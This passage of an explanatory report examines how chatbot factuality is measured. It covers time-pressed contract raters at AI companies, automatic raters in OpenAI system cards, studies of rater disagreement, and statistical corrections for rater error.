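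Huang and colleagues acknowledge the risk, which will grow because they plan to let programs do most of the auditing in future. They have promised to keep measuring accuracy on the test claims, and to start a new audit only when a program does better on these than the current benchmark. Once changes add up to more than 5% of the labels, experts will review the benchmark again. Each version will come with a list of changes, and anyone who reports a score should name the version they used. They will also publish the reasons for each label, so outsiders can challenge them.

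The test claims are much better at detecting when labels become too lenient than when they become too strict, because they include 120 planted errors but only 23 true claims. A more balanced test would need about 100 more true claims, and separate scores for true and false ones.

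## Contracted raters at AI companies

The specialists in the DeepFact study took about 25 minutes per claim. People who rate chatbot answers for a living often have far less time, and most of what outsiders know about their rubrics comes from leaked documents and the workers. OpenAI has published more about how it calculates its factuality figures, but an automatic rater produces those figures, and people only check its ratings.

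### Three minutes and a quick search

Google gets its raters from outside firms. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, drew on accounts from six of these workers and on instructions shared with Bloomberg. Contractors rated Bard's answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, for as little as $14 an hour. They sometimes had as little as three minutes to audit an answer.

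A rater would then have about 22 seconds for each claim in an eight-claim answer, even if reading the answer took no time. The experts in ExpertQA, who also worked quickly, averaged 2.4 minutes.

Under the instructions, raters had to make sure that an answer contained no "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", but they could go by their "current knowledge or quick web search". When judging helpfulness, they did not have to do "a rigorous fact check".

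One example in the instructions was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The instructions called this "verifiably incorrect" but minor in context. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, objected that such errors help chatbots seem correct on details when they aren't. Both views are reasonable, because the instructions were about helpfulness and Hanna's objection was about factuality. Someone who wants to know who Jackson was loses little from a wrong film date. But the date is still false, and a company that used these helpfulness ratings to measure factuality would overestimate its model's accuracy.

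Google replied that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy. It also said that the ratings don't directly affect what its models write, and that it has other ways to improve accuracy. So a three-minute deadline doesn't prove that Bard was badly checked, but outsiders can't tell which tasks were meant to measure accuracy or how long raters had for them.

### When raters may skip

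In December 2024, Google changed its rule on when raters could skip prompts, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing a TechCrunch report on internal guidance. Raters at GlobalLogic, another contractor, had been able to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or maths. Under the new guidance, they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it had harmful content that required a special consent form.

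One contractor protested that the point of skipping was to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google answered that raters also judge style and format, which they can do without knowing the subject. That defence is fair for ratings of format, but for factuality, the parts a rater doesn't understand may be the ones that most need checking. Suppose an answer about lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, makes ten claims. The rater understands six general ones, all true, but not the four about dosage, one of which is wrong. Judged on those six claims alone, the answer would be rated 100% accurate when it is actually 90% accurate, and the error could hurt somebody. The note helps only if someone reads it and has the other four claims checked.

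Google also said that the ratings, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. Combining many ratings cancels out raters' random mistakes, but it won't reveal a wrong dose that hardly any rater would recognise. The company pointed to its new FACTS Grounding benchmark as well, which measures whether an answer sticks to a supplied document, so it can't catch a wrong dose that a chatbot gives from memory.

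Google DeepMind also discouraged crowd raters from skipping prompts in its published experiment, and there are good reasons to keep hard prompts in a score. If raters could label individual claims as outside their knowledge, hard prompts would stay in the score and no one would have to guess.

### Time targets and pay

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week.

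One contractor on Google projects described "fact-checking all day" under close monitoring, with five minutes per task. A worker at Telus, another supplier of raters, said that pay covered only the estimated time. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater who took ten minutes on a five-minute task would earn $7.50 an hour. ExpertQA, by contrast, paid a bonus to raters who needed longer.

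The union tried out the questionnaire on its own members, then spread it through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. Respondents worked for 28 firms, and many did jobs other than fact-checking. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often factuality raters run out of time. Individual raters' accounts are more useful, and the five minutes they mention is close to the three minutes in Google's documents from 2023.

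Raters who skip tasks for lack of time can also bias a score. A former worker at Outlier, another platform, described having to read and grade essay-length texts in about five minutes. Raters are most likely to skip tasks like that, and if long answers contain a higher share of errors than short ones, skipping them makes the model look more accurate.

Raters' high accuracy scores may not be good evidence that their labels are right either. A GlobalLogic worker said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy with instructions that did not cover the range of answers they saw. The former Outlier worker, an expert in business, recalled being marked down by a reviewer who had no such expertise. When a rater's job depends on matching the reviewer, guessing the reviewer's choice can be safer than giving the right label.

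### OpenAI's automatic rater

AI companies often release a system card with a new model, a document that describes how they tested it. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access looked for factual errors in answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. It sorted the errors into major and minor ones. The results appear in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

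| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5's thinking version made almost as many correct claims as o3, so saying less isn't the main reason for its lower error rate.

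The second column depends heavily on what counts as "major". If the first column pools all claims, o3 made about 1.1 incorrect claims per response, yet only 22% of its responses had a major error. Either most of the errors were minor or a few responses contained many errors. OpenAI doesn't define "major" or "minor" in the card, and a rater who followed Google's example would count the *Moonwalker* date as a minor error.

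To check the automatic rater, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and their judgments matched the rater's 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the automatic rater tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since the DeepFact specialists missed many of the errors planted in reports on their own questions. But OpenAI was judging its own program, as Wei and colleagues had done with SAFE. It also doesn't report how often the program was right, how many claims people checked, or how long they had.

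The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the error rates in the chart. The program called at most 13% of any model's claims incorrect. If the people checked an ordinary sample of these claims, they could disagree with the program on 25% of them only by calling at least 12% incorrect, almost all of them claims that the program had not flagged. If each side flagged 13%, chance agreement would be about 77%, and Cohen's kappa would be about −0.1.

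A program that bad is unlikely to have reassured OpenAI. More likely, the sample contained a much larger share of flagged claims than ordinary conversations do, or the people could also answer "unsure". If the program and the people each called half of the sampled claims incorrect, 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.5, which is mediocre but far better than chance. Without knowing the make-up of the sample, readers can't tell much from the 75% about how far to trust the 4.5%.

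The card describes a second test, on questions from LongFact and FActScore, in much more detail. In this test, o3 listed the claims and checked them, and OpenAI printed its instructions in full. They exclude claims that have nothing to do with the prompt and statements about "something imaginative", such as those in a story or poem. They don't mention advice or how-to steps, but they limit the list to "real-world facts" about things like people, places and events, so o3 would probably leave out "Simmer the beans for five minutes". It may make up to three web searches per claim and must answer "true", "false" or "unsure". A claim doesn't count as an error if the evidence contradicts it only because o3 reworded it badly when listing it.

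On these questions, GPT-5's thinking version made over five times fewer errors than o3. On the realistic conversations, its error rate was about 2.8 times lower. o3 also graded its own answers, so any leniency towards them would have made GPT-5's lead look smaller. The two ratios may differ because of the questions, the rubric or both.

The instructions don't settle how to count "unsure" claims, and OpenAI reports "claim-level error rates" without giving the share of those labels.

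### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI later tested GPT-5.5, and then GPT-6 Astra, on cases that users had flagged. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses prompts from real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI expects the error rates to be much higher than in everyday use because the cases are unusually difficult. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

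The errors users report have bothered a real person, which is a clear advantage over errors found with invented questions. But users can report only the errors they notice. Someone who believes a wrong drug dose won't report it, so the most convincing errors are probably underrepresented.

Choosing prompts on which an old model failed can also favour a new model. Suppose each model gets 10% of all prompts wrong, but mostly different ones. On the chosen prompts, the old model will often fail again, while the new one will fail on only about 10%. The new model will then look far better, although the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI identifies the source of the conversations only as "prior models", so outsiders can't estimate how much this helped Astra.

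The first measure also penalises longer answers. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 18% of answers with ten claims contain an error, compared with 55% of answers with 40 claims. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't describe the rater or any human check of the ratings or the users' flags. Users sometimes flag true statements as errors, and a model that repeated one would lose a point.

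OpenAI also gave a single hallucination rate for Astra in its announcement on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate was 4.2% at first, 2% later that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next evening. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Sol's rate was therefore 2.9 times Astra's in the original version and 4.7 times Astra's in the afternoon version.

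OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. A few points is a lot when the rate is 4.2%. Whether chance could explain the change depends on the number of items in the test. The margin of error would be about 1.8 points with 500 items and about 0.6 with 5,000. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give this number. Since both models' rates fell and rose together, OpenAI may have changed the test or the rater, but outsiders can't know unless it publishes what changed. It did publish a brief, dated note about a set of health scores in the same system card, attributing that correction to a misconfiguration.

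### What a reader would need to know

The parts of the two cards that deal with hallucinations leave most of the rating process out:

| | GPT-5, realistic conversations | GPT-5, public questions | GPT-6 Astra, flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating instructions | Not given | Printed in full | Not given |
| Limit on searching | Not given | Three searches per claim | Not given |
| Treatment of fiction | Not given | Left out | Not given |
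| Share of "unsure" labels | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Agreement with people | 75% | Not given | Not given |

A company can't publish its users' conversations, but it can publish a rubric, as the middle column shows. It would also need to publish the raters' time or search limit, since a 5% error rate is weaker evidence if the rater had time for only one search. It would also need to report the share of text excluded as not applicable and the share the rater couldn't settle. If 10% of claims were marked unsure and stayed in the total, a reported error rate of 5% could mean a true rate anywhere from 5% to 15%, even if every other label is right.

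A single percentage is not enough to describe how well an automatic rater agrees with human raters. Suppose an automatic rater flags 50 of 1,000 claims as false. People confirm 80% of those and find errors in 3% of the claims it accepted. Overall agreement is 96%, but the same rater would score 88.5% on a sample made up equally of flagged and accepted claims. If the company reported the 80% and the 3% separately, readers could count 40 confirmed errors and about 28 missed ones, and correct the error rate from 5% to about 7%. Two people would also need to judge some of the same claims independently, to show how much of the disagreement comes from the people rather than the automatic rater.

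## How rater disagreement changes a score

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tested five published methods for training language models to be more factual (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH). They applied each method to the same Llama model and used VeriScore to extract and check the claims in the answers. Two of the researchers then independently labelled the same 300 claims.

### Two people and 300 claims

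Two hundred of the claims came from biographies and 100 from answers to other fact-seeking prompts. For each claim, the annotators saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences, up to ten web search results and, for biographies, up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article. They did not see VeriScore's verdict and were not allowed to run their own searches or rely on what they already knew. They judged whether the web results supported the claim, whether Wikipedia did, and whether the claim was relevant to the prompt. The table gives the share of claims with matching labels, followed by Cohen's kappa.

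| Whose labels | Web support | Wikipedia support | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator and program | 79.7% (0.58) | 79.2% (0.50) | 83.5% (0.62) |
| Second annotator and program | 75.1% (0.49) | 67.7% (0.32) | 78.0% (0.53) |
| The two annotators | 77.8% (0.50) | 82.1% (0.64) | 84.2% (0.54) |
| Program, where the annotators agreed | 84.2% (0.65) | 77.5% (0.50) | 86.2% (0.62) |

On web support, the program agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Its 84.2% in the last row is higher because that row leaves out the 58 claims the annotators disagreed on, which were probably the hardest.

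Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. VeriScore sometimes extracts fragments, such as the song title "One Moment More" from a list of a singer's releases, and marks them as supported. The annotators seem to have handled such items differently. The first gave a web-support label to 261 items and the second to 289, so the second must have labelled at least 13 of the 24 non-claims.

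These percentages describe agreement on a balanced sample, not on all the claims in the study. The researchers took 50 claims from each of the six models (the untrained one and the five trained ones) and spread them evenly over the four combinations of the program's labels, supported or unsupported and relevant or irrelevant. The FAITH model wrote 0.6 claims per biography, while the others wrote 23 to 30. It therefore supplied a sixth of the sample but less than 1% of all the biography claims.

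The share of claims that VeriScore accepts has a larger effect. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so agreement with VeriScore rises as it accepts more claims. It accepted about 43% of the untrained model's claims in biographies and 68% in the other answers. If annotators confirmed its verdicts at the same rates in both groups, agreement would be about 79% on biographies and 87% on the other answers.

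At those rates, the web results would support about 62% of the untrained model's biography claims, compared with the 43% that VeriScore marked as supported. This estimate is rough because it ignores claims on which the annotators disagreed. Amatya and colleagues conclude only that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low.

### How two choices moved the ranking

They also measured how scores change when irrelevant claims earn no credit. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it might not have information about him, then added that garden designers consider climate and soil. The evidence supports these irrelevant claims, so they raised the model's score.

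| Model | Biographies, all claims | Biographies, relevance filter | Other prompts, all claims | Other prompts, relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

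For the models that wrote long answers, the filter cut precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the other prompts. The untrained model fell from second place to fifth on biographies, and FactGRPO fell from first to joint fourth on the other prompts. Most of the gaps between these models were too small to be statistically significant, so small changes in precision could reorder them.

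A language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and it removed too many. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The real effect of irrelevant claims is therefore smaller than the table shows.

FAITH's 10.1% has a different cause. Many of its answers contained no claims, and the researchers scored those as zero. Excluding those answers, its precision would be 78.1%, higher than any figure in the table.

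Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points for the models with long answers, and it also changed the models' ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. Someone who used only Wikipedia would conclude that FactGRPO had improved the model's precision, though the web results showed no improvement.

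### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements arise before anyone looks at evidence, because raters divide the text differently. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) give the example "The dog was brown and very tall", which could be one fact or two. If the dog was brown but small, the sentence scores 0% as one fact and 50% as two. Schmidt and colleagues had two people independently split three German administrative documents into facts, and also compared people with language models. Agreement stayed highly variable even after several revisions of the guidelines. Three documents is a small sample, but programs also divide text inconsistently. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

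Raters who agree on the claim may still interpret its wording differently. "The customer was frustrated" could mean that she complained, or only that she sounded worried. Evidence can also be ambiguous. *VeriTrail* has an "inconclusive" label for sources that allow both verdicts without clearly favouring either.

Raters also reach different verdicts because they have seen different sources. In one of *VeriTrail*'s datasets, annotators checked claims against the nine or ten news articles linked to a question, while one of the paper's authors could consult the full collection of 1,479. The linked articles were enough to judge 87% of the claims. For the other 13%, a careful annotator who saw only those articles could easily have disagreed with the author without either making a mistake.

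Some raters are stricter than others. If a source gives a crowd of 463 and the model writes "about 500", one rater will accept the claim and another will reject it, and both will probably do the same with the next rounded number. Careless errors are less consistent. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects the same claim another time.

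One round of labels isn't enough to tell a strict rater from a careless one, so Chew and colleagues used a dataset with two. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs, then reviewed the labels and explanations two months later. Errors varied more between pairs of sentences than between annotators or rounds, and the odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotators' labels to identify which pairs were ambiguous. Fact-checkers may differ more than these annotators did, since they have to find evidence as well as interpret it.

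### Clearer rules and smaller units

If unclear rules cause much of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it. Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FECT* on claims a program made about customer service conversations, such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". Two annotators who labelled claims by their own idea of "factual" agreed with a kappa of only 0.28.

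The researchers then wrote a shared guideline that breaks each claim into parts. Annotators look for an explicit mention in the conversation of concrete words such as "plan" and "dentist", but for descriptive words such as "specific", it is enough that the customer implied them. They then look for implied evidence of feelings and choices. Finally, they check the relation between the parts, in this case whether the dentist was the reason for choosing the plan. If any part fails, annotators mark the whole claim non-factual. With this guideline, kappa rose to 0.58.

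Kappa later reached 0.82, but only after the researchers had removed claims on which people could reasonably disagree. Their published set has 410 claims, 345 of them factual, and leaves out 31 disputed claims about feelings and 53 about relations. Factual claims make up 84% of the published set, but would make up between 70% and 87% if the 84 disputed claims were included, depending on how they were rated. Removing disputed claims makes sense when testing programs, which requires firm answers, but it makes the kappa of 0.82 weak evidence of how well people agree on ordinary claims of this kind.

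Practice may account for some of the rise from 0.28 to 0.58, since no comparison group labelled the claims again without the guideline. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide better evidence that rules matter, although they classified political texts by topic rather than checking facts. For one topic, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then relabelled the same texts. Their agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent language models they tested also agreed with them more often under the new instructions. The models had no practice from the first round, so practice can't explain their improvement. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow.

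Having raters judge smaller units can also reduce disagreement. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether summaries were faithful to a source. In one, raters gave the whole summary a single score. In the other, they marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the marks. Three people rated each of 120 summaries. The table shows the typical standard deviation of their scores for a summary, on a 100-point scale.

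| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, but the clause ratings gave narrower margins of error. Different raters could account for part of the improvement on the stories, since the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study.

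Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose two raters each reject 5 of 25 clauses, with no clause in common. Both give the summary 80%, so the spread between their scores is zero even though they disagree about ten clauses. This cancelling is useful for a score that compares systems, but a developer who wants to know which statements are wrong needs raters to agree on individual clauses, which the spread doesn't measure.

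Rating every clause is expensive, so Krishna and colleagues tested having each person rate only a random half. The ranking of the summaries stayed close to the one from rating every clause, but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%.

### Disagreement that a vote hides

Most studies combine the raters' labels for each claim into one, usually by majority vote. Suppose three raters check 100 claims from each of two models, and the majority accepts 80 claims from each. The raters accept all 80 of the first model's claims unanimously, but split two to one on 20 of the second model's 80. Both models score 80%, although a reader has more reason to doubt the second score.

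Schmidt and colleagues argue that this kind of disagreement is a sign that the rules are incomplete and should be revised. Nakamura and colleagues agree, but add that some texts stay ambiguous under any usable rules. In their study, language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided the human coders, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the texts or the instructions. They recommend revising the rules until revision stops helping, then calculating the result twice, counting every ambiguous text first one way and then the other. The two results form a range, like the one for claims that raters can't settle. The range will be too narrow if researchers overlook ambiguous texts, so Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a second reading is defensible.

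Facts are less open to interpretation than political texts, so when raters disagree about a fact, one of them may simply have made a mistake. For example, if one rater denies that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, reporting the disagreement as ambiguity would make a simple fact look uncertain. Researchers can often tell mistakes from real ambiguity by showing each rater the other's evidence and asking again. If one rater changes their mind, their first label was probably a mistake. If both can still defend their readings, the vote hid a real ambiguity, which the study should report.

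### What rater errors do to a score

Even when every claim is clearly true or false, rater errors change the score in a predictable way. Let *p* be the share of a model's claims that are true, *s* the chance that a rater marks a true claim true, and *t* the chance that a rater marks a false claim false. True claims that the rater accepts make up *sp* of the total. The rater also wrongly accepts a share 1 − *t* of the false claims, which adds (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*). The share that the rater marks true is therefore:

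observed share = *sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)

Single crowd raters in the Google DeepMind study were right 75.1% of the time. If that figure holds for both true and false claims, a model with 90% true claims and one with 80% would score:

0.751 × 0.9 + 0.249 × 0.1 = 70.1%

0.751 × 0.8 + 0.249 × 0.2 = 65.1%

Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models has shrunk from ten points to five. In general, rater errors multiply the gap by *s* + *t* − 1, which is about 0.5 here. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. With perfect labels, the ten-point gap would be twice its standard error at about 100 claims per model, but with these raters the five-point gap needs about 700 to reach the same ratio.

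The same accuracy can also come from raters with very different habits, and these change the scores in different ways:

| Raters | *s* | *t* | Model with 90% true claims | Model with 80% true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Equally accurate on both kinds | 0.751 | 0.751 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| Trusting | 0.95 | 0.5 | 90.5% | 86% |
| Suspicious | 0.7 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 57% |

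Trusting raters give the better model almost exactly the right score, because the false claims they accept offset the true ones they reject, but they still halve the gap between the two models' scores. If suspicious raters check the better model and trusting raters check the other, the worse model scores 22 points higher. Each rater should therefore check claims from both models, ideally without knowing which model wrote each claim.

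### Correcting the score

Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (observed share + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

For the first model, this is (0.701 + 0.751 − 1) / 0.502, or 90%. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as raters, but it works equally well for people.

Researchers rarely know *s* and *t*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a calibration set, which contains items with known answers. If the set has only 50 true and 50 false claims, each estimate could easily be off by ten points. Suppose both estimates are 0.75. If the real values are 0.80, the model with 90% true claims gets a corrected score of 98%. If they are 0.70, it gets 82%.

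*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable as *s* + *t* approaches 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. When *s* + *t* equals 1, raters accept true and false claims equally often, so their labels contain no information about how many claims are true. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists doing better than random guessing as an assumption of the method. The formula can also return impossible values. With *s* and *t* at 0.751, an observed share of 80% becomes 110%, so the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

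Rater error is hardest to correct for when comparing models, because raters' error rates may differ from one model to the other. Suppose that 80% of the claims are true for both models, but the second writes about more obscure subjects. Raters accept 85% of the first model's true claims and 75% of the second's, and they catch 75% of the false claims for both. The observed scores are 73% and 65%. A researcher who assumes that raters accept 80% of true claims for both models will adjust these scores to 87% and 73%. The eight-point gap was entirely due to rater error, and the adjustment increases it to about 15 points.

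Estimating the rates separately for each model avoids this problem, but it requires more calibration claims and adds uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions of an experiment separately and accounted for the uncertainty in every rate. The difference could lie anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so the corrected data couldn't show which condition scored higher. In another comparison from the same experiment, changing seven of 600 labels would have removed the difference.

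The calibration claims also have to resemble those in the main study. The audit by Amatya and colleagues can't be used to calculate *s* and *t* for VeriScore directly, because they chose claims according to VeriScore's verdict. If a program accepts most claims, a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims will overrepresent true claims that the program wrongly rejected, making *s* look too low. Their data do show how often people confirm each verdict, which is enough for a rough correction like the 62% estimate for biographies.

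### Why more ratings may not help

A larger sample doesn't correct for rater errors or for evidence that hurried raters miss. With 10,000 claims, the model with 90% true claims would still score 70.1%, give or take about one point.

Extra raters help only if their mistakes differ. The crowd raters at Google DeepMind often misjudged the same sentences, so their majority verdicts would preserve only about six points of the ten-point gap, compared with eight if their mistakes had been independent. Voting can't fix a mistake that all the raters make, as in Chew and colleagues' example of two raters who both mark the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression as "unverifiable".

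Claims from the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together. If a biography confuses two people with the same surname, most of its claims will be wrong for the same reason. One person often rates the whole answer, so misreading the prompt can affect every label. The standard adjustment multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *r* is the correlation between them. Suppose a study has 1,000 claims from 100 answers, a score of 80% and a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 2.8 times as large, and the margin of error grows from 2.5 points to 4.1, about the same as for 360 independent claims.

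Researchers can resample whole answers instead of assuming a correlation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with scientific papers, drawing 82 papers at random thousands of times and keeping each paper's items together. Amatya and colleagues avoided the problem in their audit by taking at most one claim from each response.

High agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate either. Two raters who accept every claim without reading it will agree completely, and if 80% of the claims are true, both will be right 80% of the time. When there are only two possible labels, one rater must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the disagreement rate limits their average accuracy. In the audit, the annotators disagreed about web support on 22.2% of the claims, so their average accuracy can't be above 88.9%. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, it would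 be about 87%. If both misread the same search results, it could be far lower at the same level of agreement. Only claims with known answers, or a more thorough check by someone else, would reveal these shared mistakes.

### What 64 studies left out

Readers need to know at least how many people rated each item, what instructions they had and how often they agreed. Schmidtová and colleagues looked for these details in 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024.

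| Missing detail | Evaluations, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Checks on the quality of the ratings, such as training or a trial round | 41 |
| Raters' pay | 37 |
| The screen or form that raters used | 34 |
| Measure of agreement | 20 |
| Raters' qualifications | 19 |
| Guidelines | 18 |
| Who the raters were | 14 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Definition of hallucination | 5 |
| Type of rating | 2 |

Only eight evaluations gave all ten details, and only six included examples in their guidelines. According to the survey's text, 27 evaluations did not report agreement, while the chart behind this table shows 20 without a measure. The survey doesn't explain the difference, but some evaluations may have named a measure without giving a result.

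Schmidtová and colleagues classed 20 of the reported levels of agreement in their survey as high, 15 as medium and only two as low, which looks suspiciously good. They suspect that researchers with poor agreement often didn't report it, perhaps because peer reviewers hold it against them. Their data can't confirm this, but it would explain why low agreement is so rare in the survey when it is easy to find elsewhere. They ask reviewers not to reject a study for low agreement if the researchers took proper care and discuss the result.

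Most of the evaluations compared summaries or other text with a source document, and only seven used outside knowledge, so the survey may not describe factuality studies exactly. The survey's authors also did not measure how far they agreed, because the work took too long. Each evaluation went to one author, and two authors later went over all the entries.
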